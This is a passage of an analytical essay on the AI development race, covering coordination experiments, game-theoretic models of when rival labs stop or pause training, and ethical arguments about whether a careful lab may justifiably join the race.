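The weakest-link game is a stag hunt for a whole group. The result depends on whoever does least, as when one careless company can cause an accident that discredits an industry. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), the economists Jordi Brandts and David Cooper put students into "firms" of four. Each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned

200 − 5 × own hours + B × the lowest number of hours anyone worked

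where B is a bonus rate. With B at 6, everyone earns 200 if nobody works and 240 if all four work 40 hours. But a player who works 40 hours while someone else works none earns nothing. Matching the others is always the best reply, so the game has five equilibria, one for each level of effort.

When everyone is at zero hours, a player who moves up to 10 pays 50, and she gets back 60 only if the other three also move up. For the move to be worthwhile, she needs to be at least 83 per cent sure that all three will join her. Most groups fell to low effort within the ten rounds they played with these payoffs.

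Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus. At B = 14, the same player needs to be only 36 per cent sure, and many groups did raise their effort. Yet a large increase worked no better than a small one, and groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there when the bonus fell again. The higher bonus seems to have helped mainly by prompting all four players to try again at the same time.

The groups that escaped depended on members who raised their hours sharply as soon as the bonus rose and kept them up while the others caught up. When the slower members did not respond within a few rounds, the early movers tended to give up. First movers have to hold out long enough for others to see that the effort wasn't a mistake, and until the last member moves, they pay for extra hours and get nothing back. It also helps if people can see who has moved. In a related experiment, Brandts and Cooper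 found that groups recovered more easily when members learned everyone's hours than when they learned only the lowest number. The lowest number is zero whether one member of a four-person group isn't working or all four aren't, so members who see only that number can't tell whether anyone has moved.

Talk can help here, although followers in Hermalin's model ignore it. In *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (2007), Brandts and Cooper gave each group a manager who could set the bonus and, in some versions, send messages. Messages raised effort more than bonuses did. The most effective ones simply asked for a particular high level of effort and pointed out that everyone would gain from it. A manager has little reason to lie about this, since all the players prefer the high-effort result and will work for it if they expect the others to.

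*Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2015) tested leadership in a harder version of the weakest-link game, with small gains from coordination compared with the cost of effort. Leaders who suggested an effort level and leaders who went first both helped new groups somewhat, but neither was enough for groups that had already settled into low effort, because some members did not follow. In a public-goods game, a group loses only the contribution of a member who doesn't follow, but in a weakest-link game one such member is enough to waste everyone else's extra effort.

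### Tipping points

Other experiments measure how many people must change before the rest do. Damon Centola and colleagues, in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired players saw a photograph of a face and each proposed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Each group soon settled on one name.

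The researchers then added a committed minority, people working for them who always used the same new name. When this minority made up about 25 per cent of the group or more, most of the other players switched to the new name, but smaller minorities failed. Near the threshold, one extra person could be enough to cause the switch.

A committed quarter of the players can be enough to replace the old name, even though most partners still use it, because a player will sometimes happen to meet several committed partners in a row. That player then switches, which makes the next player slightly more likely to switch.

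In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler studied a norm that had become harmful. Players' preferences gradually shifted towards a new choice, but anyone who switched early paid a penalty for differing from the others. A model in which people switch once enough others have done so correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old norm in 96 per cent of cases. Many groups kept the norm long after most members would have gained from changing. This happened even when groups could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high.

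Giving players a common understanding that change would benefit them helped most. This result gives some support to public statements like the one AI employees signed in July 2026. The players who switched first tended to dislike conformity and to be more willing to take risks.

It is tempting to apply the 25 per cent figure to an industry, and to conclude that two firms out of six could tip the rest. The figure doesn't carry over, for several reasons:

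- Five firms don't meet at random. Each watches all the others, so there are no lucky runs of meetings to start the change. The share also moves in jumps, from 20 per cent with one firm to 40 per cent with two.
- The names were equally good, and nobody gained by using the old one once others had switched. A ticket seller that keeps hiding its fees gains more customers with every rival that stops.
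- The committed minority was on the researchers' side and paid nothing for losing round after round. A firm bears the cost itself and can change its mind.
- Firms differ in size. Three small sellers may matter less than one large one, and if the least careful firm sets the risk for everyone, the share that has to change is 100 per cent.

Even without these problems, the threshold depends on the payoffs. If firms met in random pairs and played the stag hunt with the payoffs used earlier, a firm that considered only what the others were currently doing would restrain itself once two-thirds of them did.

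### From students to firms

Participants earned an average of 6 euros for half an hour in Gächter and Renner's experiment, and about £11.50 for up to an hour in Potters and colleagues' experiment. It is easier to be generous, or to wait a few rounds for slow partners, when you risk only a little money than when you run a frontier lab that may lose billions if it falls behind.

The students were also spending only their own money. A chief executive who makes a costly first move spends shareholders' money and has to explain this to a board. StubHub's chief executive lost his job after making such a move. An executive may want to return a rival's favor as much as a student does, but has less freedom to do so.

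Players in most of these games start every round equal. Someone who gave nothing in the last round has more money to take home but no advantage in the next one. In AI, a company that trains while its rivals pause may use the better model to build its successor, so rivals that lose one round can fall further behind in the next. This makes waiting for followers riskier than it is in the laboratory.

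Some differences work in the other direction. Firms can talk, hire auditors and ask for laws, while most of the students could communicate only through their choices. A firm that chooses to go first may also be more persistent than a student picked at random to lead.

The groups in the public-goods experiments kept the same members throughout, so four students who all give their 20 tokens have solved their problem. An industry can gain new members, however, and if five firms all hold back, they make the market more attractive to a sixth.

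## Mathematical models of whether a rival stops when one firm stops

While players in the laboratory games earned more money by ignoring the leader's example, an AI company that keeps racing after a rival stops may end up with nothing, because a disaster caused by its AI could ruin both companies. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of races that include this danger. Researchers can use the most recent ones to calculate how far a rival would go after another firm had stopped.

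### Speed against safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal article 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

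If no team knows how able anyone is, itself included, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Two teams that thought each other's success only half as bad as a disaster would choose complete safety. If two bitter rivals know each other's ability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because the stronger team chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. The teams choose once and at the same time, so none of them can stop and see what the others do.

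Askell and colleagues name five factors that favour cooperation: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss from cooperating when a rival doesn't, a small gain from exploiting a rival that cooperates, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. Each changes one term in the condition for restraint in the stag hunt. For example, if each firm received 1 instead of 2 when both raced, a firm would need to be only one-half sure, instead of two-thirds sure, that its rival would hold back.

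The danger of disaster can also change which game the firms are playing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post from August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, makes the point with a few payoffs. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If it is built safely, the winner gains W and the loser loses W. With probability *q* the winner loses control of it, and both sides lose D. A side that builds alone therefore expects

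(1 − *q*)W − *q*D

which is negative once *q* is above W/(W + D). Beyond that point the best reply to restraint is restraint, and the game is a stag hunt. Racing remains the best reply to racing, however, because holding back doesn't remove the danger and gives up the chance of winning. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the switch comes at a 10 per cent chance of disaster. One commenter objected that people who expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age may value victory much more highly. If they value it as much as they fear disaster, the switch comes at 50 per cent.

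*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms makes the industry faster and the outcome more dangerous. If the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching the goal would, on average, leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

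In one model, if a firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. It assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, in which case the size of the shared danger doesn't affect whether a player delays. Whether rivals slow down therefore depends a good deal on how much a firm can still earn in second place.

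### Where a firm would stop

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an agreement to pause would be very hard to enforce. The economists Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask what two firms would do without an agreement.

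Each firm improves its technology at the same constant speed until it stops for good, so its technology level equals the time it has spent racing. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or risk of disaster per unit of time, depends only on the more advanced technology. Once both firms have stopped, there is no further risk, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

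A firm that continues for another moment raises all its future profits by some percentage, but it also risks losing them all. It should stop when the probability of that loss rises to equal the percentage gain.

In the main example, progress raises the value of a firm's product at a rate *b* and also increases its market share. The strength of this rivalry is *g*. A firm with a share *s* gains *b* + *g*(1 − *s*) from further progress, so firms with larger shares gain less. The hazard starts at *h* and grows at a rate *k*.

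Two firms that are level have half the market each, so each gains *b* + *g*/2 by moving ahead of a rival that stands still. The hazard catches up with this gain at

ceiling = (1/*k*) ln((*b* + *g*/2)/*h*)

With *b* = 0.3, *g* = 1, *h* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.4, this is ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.47. It is called the ceiling because treating the rival as frozen is the most optimistic assumption a firm can make. If a firm wants to stop even under that assumption, it has no reason to go on under a more realistic one.

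The floor, about 1.91 here, is where a firm would stop if its rival were still at the starting line, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as the position of a monopolist. By then the firm has 87 per cent of the market and little more to gain. The race never ends before a firm reaches the floor, because having a rival closer behind only increases the gain from progress.

Without rivalry (*g* = 0), the floor and the ceiling are both about 1.01. Two firms that could sign a binding agreement would also stop there, because firms that advance together keep half the market each and gain only *b*. The chance of disaster before everyone stops is 22 per cent at 1.01, compared with 44 per cent at the floor and 78 per cent at the ceiling with rivalry. These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for AI, but they show how much of the danger can come from rivalry alone.

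### Why a visible stop can halt a rival

Suppose both firms have reached 3.47, and A stops in full view of B. If B pulled ahead, its gain would start at 0.8 and shrink as its market share grew, while the hazard is already 0.8 and rising. So B stops at once. A can foresee this. If A went on instead, the best it could hope for is that B stands still, and even then the extra profit would not be worth the risk. So both firms stop. This only requires each firm to see what the other does and know that the other has made the same calculation. Neither has to trust the other's promises or care about anyone else's safety.

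Before the ceiling, a rival does not stop immediately. The table uses the formulas above and Fudenberg and Koh's discount rate of 0.1.

| A stops at | B stops at | Chance of disaster | A's expected profit, if stopping at the ceiling is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 44% | 28 |
| 1.01 | 2.34 | 54% | 52 |
| 2 | 2.79 | 64% | 74 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 74% | 93 |
| 3.47 | 3.47 | 78% | 100 |

B treats A's early stop as an opportunity, as Karnofsky thinks some of Anthropic's rivals would. But B also stops sooner than it would have otherwise, because with A out of the race it soon has most of the market and less to gain from each further step. If A stops at 1.01, the chance of disaster falls from 78 to 54 per cent, A loses about half its expected profit, and B nearly doubles its own.

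Two firms that care only about profit will therefore both wait until the ceiling to stop. This is a bad equilibrium, because each could expect about 45 per cent more profit if both stopped at 1.01 instead. Before the ceiling, the firms are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which a firm that stops alone sacrifices profit. At the ceiling they are in a stag hunt, in which one firm's visible stop leads the other to stop too. A firm whose owners care about people outside the company might still choose to stop early, and its rival carrying on for a while would not by itself make that stop futile.

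The benefit of stopping early depends on the market. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, progress raises a firm's profits by the same percentage however far ahead it is. B then continues to the same point no matter how early A stops, so stopping early lowers A's profit without reducing the danger. Before stopping early, a firm would want to know whether a larger lead would weaken its rival's incentive to continue.

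The halt at the ceiling also requires both firms to agree on how high the hazard is. Suppose A is right about the hazard but B thinks it is half as high. If A stops at 3.47, B will carry on until about 4.40, when the chance of disaster is 91 per cent. Anything that convinces B of the true hazard would do more good than A's stop. A firm therefore has a selfish reason to share its evidence of danger with rivals before it stops.

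### When the news arrives late

A rival may not learn at once that a firm has stopped. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed its training pause only afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh therefore let B find out after a random lag. Until then, B keeps developing, so A loses customers and is still exposed to a disaster.

They work this out for a simpler race, in which the hazard is constant and already so high that both firms would like to stop together now. The hazard is 1 per unit of time, so a disaster comes after one unit on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. With an average lag of one unit, the possible outcomes are worth the following to A, as multiples of its current profit per unit of time:

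| Outcome | Value to A |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| B stops now, and A stops when it finds out | 6.9 |
| A stops now, and B stops when it finds out | 4.7 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| A stops now, and B never stops | 0.7 |

Firms A and B would each rather stop first than race until disaster, but each would prefer that the other stop first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which each side wants the fight to end but holds out in the hope that the other will give in.

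While both hold out, each loses value at a rate of 7.5 per unit of time. The prize for outlasting the other is whatever a firm can earn before it learns that its rival has stopped. A shorter lag makes that prize smaller, and neither firm will hold out for long to win a small prize. Once monitoring is fast enough, halving the lag roughly halves the average amount by which the firms overshoot the ceiling.

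In this example, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium when the average lag is above 15 units, because the rival would respond too late for a firm to gain enough by stopping first. The limit is this high because a safe future is worth so much more than a doomed race. At 15 units, stopping first is still just worthwhile even with only about a 6 per cent chance that the news reaches B before disaster strikes. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the limit falls to 7 units.

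A firm that reveals its pause a month late gives its rivals a month to compete against it without giving them a reason to pause too.

### When the rival might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh then make each firm unsure which type of rival it faces. A firm is either rational, with the payoffs above, or "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. A real company would behave like the crazy type if it dismissed the danger or if its owner wanted to win whatever the consequences.

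There are two ways for rational firms to stop. They can stop together at a date both expect, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. With an average lag of two units, the result depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is rational:

| Trust in the rival | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Low (below about 9%) | Every equilibrium is a race until disaster |
| Intermediate (about 9% to 17%) | Rational firms may stop together, or may race until disaster; neither is willing to stop first |
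| High (above about 17%) | Stopping together remains possible, and it is unlikely that two rational firms race forever |

In the high range, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival would otherwise probably keep racing. At 50 per cent trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 per cent in any equilibrium.

The percentages are low because the race in this example is so deadly that a firm has little to lose by stopping. With a hazard of 0.6, a firm would need to be about 38 per cent sure that its rival would also stop before stopping first was worth the risk, and there would be no intermediate range. As the danger becomes more moderate, these models come closer to the ordinary stag hunt, where a firm may need to be much surer that its rival will stop.

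Faster detection has opposite effects on the two ways of stopping. It helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival responds sooner, but it can wreck a plan to stop together. As the agreed date approaches, A may be tempted to carry on a little longer to see whether B really stops. If B does, A stops as well, and the sooner it finds out, the less it loses by having waited. If B doesn't, A has avoided stopping alone. B can reason in the same way, in which case neither stops.

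Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If the average monitoring lag is longer than about 2.3 units, waiting to see what the other does is harmful enough that the two can stop together. If the lag is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it is shorter still, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Better monitoring that cut the lag from three units to one would therefore make matters worse, and only a further cut, to below about 0.56, would undo the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly warns that verification slows a race while the technology is in development but makes the final stage less stable.

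This trap exists only when trust is fairly low. It is probably less of a problem for a firm acting alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January, than for a group of labs planning to stop on the same day. The group may need a way to keep members from waiting to see whether the others stop, such as an outside evaluator who confirms beforehand that each lab is ready to shut down its training run.

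### If firms can start again

*Racing to Ruin* models a firm that stops for good, perhaps because it has broken up its teams and could not rebuild them quickly. AI companies, however, usually pause for weeks and then resume. Fudenberg and Koh warn in the paper's July 2026 version that the ceiling on the race no longer holds if firms can restart, because threats to resume can keep the race going past that point. The same threats could also support an earlier stop.

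*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), a sequel, lets each firm speed up, slow down, pause or restart at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *v*, below a firm's top speed of 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is level with or behind safety research, and the danger grows as the firm moves further ahead of it. A pause does not remove the risk from a model that has already gone too far, but it gives safety research time to catch up.

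The firms' own progress raises profits at a rate *a* and a rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *c*. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant level of risk that would make a race from the safety line exactly as costly as the real one:

- Below (1 − *v*)(*a* − *c*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing isn't.
- Between (1 − *v*)(*a* − *c*) and (1 − *v*)*a*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
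- Above (1 − *v*)*a*, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't.

These results hold for strategies that depend only on where the firms and safety research currently stand. In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt. Faster safety research and greater patience both favour pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle range, with *a* = 2, *c* = 1, *v* = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. A firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety research and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race again without its lead, and its expected profit is about 1.5 per cent lower than if it had never slowed down. That is a small loss for finding out what a rival will do, though it would be larger for a firm with a larger lead.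 In the top range, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if it knows that its rival will race throughout.

When the firms can respond to everything that has happened so far, a threat to race forever after any lapse can also sustain pacing, but only if a firm notices the lapse in time. If a new model becomes visible only when its developer releases it, after a delay of L, a firm can race in secret and build a lead of L(1 − *v*) before its rival reacts. In the middle range, if the hazard never rises too high, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who could report on unreleased models would shorten the delay. Faster detection helps here because firms use the news to punish a cheat, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* they use it to avoid being the first to stop.

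If a firm can restart, it loses less by stopping first, but its stop is also less convincing to rivals. They may best predict what the firm will do next from what it said it would do if they kept racing.

### Lasting danger, more firms and new entrants

The result is harsher if the danger continues after everyone has stopped, for instance because companies keep running dangerous models they have already built. A firm then bears the existing risk whether or not it stops, so it considers only how much risk another step would add. In their July version, Fudenberg and Koh replace the hazard in the stopping rule with the rate at which the hazard is growing, divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate.

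With the numbers from the contest, that ratio cannot exceed 0.4, while a firm that is level with its rival gains 0.8 from going on. There is no ceiling. A uniformly higher hazard prolongs such a race because firms have less future to protect. A firm that stops training but keeps selling its riskiest model should not count on its rival to stop. The rival would be more likely to stop if both firms could also make or withdraw the models already in use.

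Real AI races also have more than two firms. The argument about the ceiling still works if every firm can see who has stopped. Each time one stops, the rest face the same problem with one fewer competitor, until only one is left. But with five equal firms in the same contest, the ceiling rises from 3.47 to about 4.26 and the chance of disaster from 78 to 89 per cent, because each firm has only a fifth of the market and more to gain by pulling ahead. If firms learn late that a rival has stopped, or doubt each other's rationality, the danger remains as long as a single firm keeps going.

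The firms are rarely equal. If a laggard stops, the leader continues much as before, but if the leader stops, the frontier stays where it is until another firm catches up. Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research. The laggard can still threaten to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep the bargain. They find that when the rewards for winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leader that wants to trade discoveries for restraint may therefore do better while its rival is still a credible threat.

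Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models allows a new firm to enter. If A and B have both stopped at 3.47 and a third firm catches up, it would have a third of the market, whereas A and B each had half, so it would have more to gain by going further. With the same formulas, it would continue to about 3.76, adding a 22 per cent chance of disaster for an industry that had survived until then. How long a third firm would take to catch up therefore matters to two firms planning to stop. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause premature deployment when moving first has advantages, but that firms may also delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments, so an entrant might not hurry.

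### If governments take part

A government could change the result by changing the firms' payoffs. In the contest, a rule that made both firms stop at 1.01 would raise each firm's expected profit by about 45 per cent compared with stopping at the ceiling. This fits Bueno de Mesquita's remark, in UChicago News, that calls for regulation "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint". He and his co-authors also find that a cautious, publicly supported AI project could encourage private firms to be more careful. Limits on computing power or other resources are less reliable, because in some markets, especially those with few competitors, firms with more resources would spend enough of them on safety to reduce the danger.

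For a firm considering a first move, the prospect of such a rule can matter more than the rival's reaction. If A stops at 1.01 and a law soon stops B as well, A avoids most of the loss in the table. If no law comes, A is left with a fifth of the market.

A government may also be a competitor. RAND modelled a race between states that weigh the advantage of reaching powerful AI first against the dangers of developing it, and its model suggests that their incentives will keep favouring acceleration. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to the United States and China as well as to companies. A government in that position could decide that its leading firm must not stop, even when the firm and its rival would both gladly do so.

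## When a failed attempt justifies joining the race

A firm that held back while its rivals pressed on may benefit from competing again. That benefit doesn't settle whether competing is right, because most of the people a reckless race would harm have no part in it. The firm can argue that everyone else breaks the rule, or that the harm will happen whatever it does. Anthropic makes the more ambitious argument that a careful company can do more good inside the race than outside it.

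### Rules that others break

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes gave the classic argument that other people's conduct can excuse a person from following a rule. He argued in chapter 15 that the laws of nature, such as keeping one's promises, always bind a person's conscience but don't always bind his actions. A man who kept them where nobody else did would make himself "a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin. But once he has enough security that others will keep them towards him, he must keep them too.

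Kavka, in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983), applied this to business. He separated offensive violations of a moral rule, by which a firm gains an advantage over competitors who keep it, from defensive ones, by which a firm avoids a disadvantage against competitors who don't. Two enemies stuck in a lift with guns drawn are both doing something that is normally wrong, but neither has a duty to lower his gun while the other keeps aiming. Kavka thought that a firm could defend itself in a similar way, within four limits:

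- No effective authority enforces the rule.
- The firm is vulnerable enough that its rivals' violations really threaten it.
- Its owners or employees would suffer serious harm if it failed, since a company has no significant right to survive for its own sake.
- What they stand to lose outweighs the harm to innocent bystanders and to competitors who still keep the rule.

Kavka took the first two from Hobbes and thought Hobbes had overlooked the last. He wrote that if the lift were full of children, it would be highly debatable whether either man may keep his gun raised.

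A frontier lab fits these limits badly. It meets the condition on enforcement, because no law yet requires it to pause. But its engineers could find other well-paid work if it closed, and the bystanders include everyone an AI disaster might hurt. A leading lab is not close to ruin either. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and had been profitable for two quarters in a row. The plea of self-defence would have been a much better fit for the 50-person company that held back its chatbot in 2022. Kavka also argued that industry leaders have a special duty to keep the rules, because other firms are more likely to copy their violations.

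A lab can reply that it races to protect the public from worse labs, not to save itself. Green (1991), in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, proposed five conditions under which "everyone's doing it" can justify conduct that is common but undesirable. They concern the harm a firm would suffer by refusing, the harm the conduct does to others, whether joining in would encourage more of it, whether refusing would discourage it, and whether refusing would leave other people worse off. The last condition leaves room for the lab's reply. But Green also wanted people to judge their conduct as a public rule, imagining that everybody knew about it and could claim the same permission. A rule that lets a lab race if it believes it is more careful than its rivals would let nearly every lab race.

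Green illustrated the last of his conditions with the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose members often argued that they had to cooperate to prevent worse suffering. He thought the argument was morally valid in form, but its factual claim usually turned out to be tragically wrong. A lab that says it is preventing something worse also relies on a prediction, and can be sincerely mistaken.

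De George (1991), in *Green and Everybody's Doing It*, objected that people do not usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a justification for an otherwise immoral act. Parents don't accept it from their children. When Abraham pleaded for Sodom, he asked God to spare the city if ten just men lived there, and did not argue that each sinner was only doing what the rest did. This objection counts against the slogan more than against Green's conditions, under which the number of people doing something matters little compared with the harm and who influences whom. But a firm that accepts those conditions has to show what would happen if it stayed out of the race, not just that its rivals are racing.

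### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons and says, correctly, that somebody else will do the work if he refuses. The same argument would excuse a hired killer, yet anyone who judges actions only by their results finds it hard to explain what is wrong with the argument.

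Glover looked for the answer in side effects. A scientist who turns down a job in a weapons laboratory could do something useful instead, which the person who takes the job might not have done. Refusing on principle may also change his colleagues' attitude a little, and it lets him campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts, he may have to live with self-contempt, or find that dishonesty spreads from his work to the rest of his life. Some effects also reinforce themselves, as in a run on a currency, where each person who stops buying gives the next a reason to stop. Glover conceded that for an obscure scientist with a family to feed, all this might not outweigh the salary. It would be different for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell, and a leading AI lab is closer to Russell's position.

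The hardest version is an example from Bernard Williams, retold in *Carbon Leakage and the Argument from No Difference* (Rendall, 2015). George, a young chemist, can take a weapons job that would otherwise go to a less scrupulous researcher, who would probably make faster progress, so George would probably slow the research by taking it. A careful lab makes a similar claim about itself.

George's case differs greatly from a new AI lab's, however, because the weapons laboratory has only one vacancy, and he keeps the zealous chemist out by filling it. The AI industry has no fixed number of places, and OpenAI and Google stayed when Anthropic joined. A new lab displaces its rivals only to the extent that it takes chips, researchers, customers or investment they would otherwise have had. Beyond that, it is one more competitor. So the excuse that someone else would have done it applies to only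 part of what the new lab does.

Some people reject Glover's approach because it judges an act only by the total result. He discusses their view as the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that falsehood may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. On this view, a lab is responsible for its own dangerous model whatever its rivals build. Anthropic took the same position in 2023, when it wrote that other companies' catastrophic risks would not make its own acceptable. Glover objected that other people can suffer when someone keeps his own hands clean in this way. He thought we can admire the character of someone who refuses and still conclude that he chose wrongly.

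Rendall writes about rich countries that refuse to cut carbon emissions because poorer ones would emit more instead. He argues that even if they are right, they profit from an injustice and ought to give up the gains, preferably by acting against climate change. By the same reasoning, an AI lab may be justified in joining a race it cannot stop and still not be entitled to keep all the profits. Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but he gives no figure.

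Rendall also states the main worry about refusing, which is that if scrupulous actors hold back and the activity just moves elsewhere, resources and power move to people with fewer scruples. Anthropic's case for joining starts from the same worry.

### The case for being at the frontier

Anthropic was already training large models before any attempt it made at restraint could fail. In its 2023 strategy statement, Anthropic said a major reason it existed was the need to study frontier models. It argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers have to see how every method changes as models grow. It added that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, the convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models.

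Anthropic admitted that this creates a difficult trade-off. Research meant to make AI safe could lead to dangerous technology sooner. But if the most safety-conscious researchers are too cautious, they will only work on models far behind the frontier, and research that the company considered vital will slow dramatically.

Anthropic also considered how its role would change with the difficulty of the problem:

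- If safety turns out to be easy, what Anthropic does matters much less, because other labs' models will probably be safe as well.
- If it is hard but possible, Anthropic would look for safe ways of training powerful systems and spread them.
- If it is essentially impossible, Anthropic would collect the evidence and sound the alarm, so that the world could stop dangerous AI from being built.

It wrote that it should act as though the worst case might be true unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. The argument for joining therefore depends partly on whether people would believe a frontier lab's warning. A frontier lab that warns the world to stop has seen the dangerous model itself, which an outside critic usually hasn't. But rivals may suspect that the warning is a commercial move.

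In Amodei's account of the race to the top, one AI company could reduce the danger from all of them by showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using "market-like forces" to make others copy it. He stresses that this does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He sets the demanding standard that the total risk from AI should be lower than if Anthropic did not exist. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its detailed risk reports can help the public oversee the industry.

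Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have said so. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because so much of it happens out of sight.

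This is the right kind of mechanism for a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival that doesn't follow loses researchers. The evidence is much weaker than the theory, because Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The mechanism also seems to work best for practices that would set a rival back less than losing researchers would. It could plausibly get a lab to publish its safety tests, but a lab would need to lose a great many recruits before it stopped training for six months.

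Amodei also cites the revenue and commercial lead that Anthropic has given up for its mission. These sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but they count towards his standard only if they changed what other companies did or made Anthropic's own models less dangerous.

In his September essay he described all this as a middle way. Not building AI, he argued, would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast would be reckless. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

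### The case against

In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged the idea that anyone has to run this race. In an ordinary arms race, the side that gets ahead is safer. But if the likely result is a system nobody can control, it will harm the winner as much as the losers, and even a selfish player has reason not to build it. She also pointed out that people have held back from human cloning, geoengineering, and other technologies that promised large benefits.

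Her argument is strongest for those who think the danger is high. In the simple race model discussed earlier, racing can still be the best response to a rival that won't stop. But that model leaves out the possibility that a new competitor makes everyone hurry. If joining would have that effect, staying out may be better even for someone who expects the others to continue.

The fear of an authoritarian lead also needs more support than it usually gets. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also doubts that we should assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy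 and alliances.

Critics also charge that Anthropic's founders helped create the race they then felt obliged to join. Much of the evidence comes from the company's own 2023 statement. In 2019, while at OpenAI, several future members of the founding team developed scaling laws, which showed that AI systems improve predictably with more computing power and data. The team then led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, which Anthropic called arguably the first modern large language model. Later, rumours of the unreleased Claude may have hurried OpenAI into launching ChatGPT.

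The usual defence is that other researchers would soon have discovered the same things, which may well be true. But this is the excuse of Glover's chemist, and it covers only the time until somebody else would have discovered them. Anthropic generally doesn't publish its capabilities research, which weakens the charge but doesn't remove it, because safety work can speed up the industry too. Training models on human feedback makes them better behaved and also much easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged that people in the field often debate whether this was "really" safety research, and answered that it was.

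Matuschak objected in *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 statement, that the statement hardly discussed incentives. He expected founders, funders and employees to face enormous pressure to accelerate, and thought a company claiming it would resist needed to explain how. He also found no explanation of why other labs would pay attention to the safety work Anthropic published. Amodei's story about recruits, told three and a half years later, is an answer to the second complaint.

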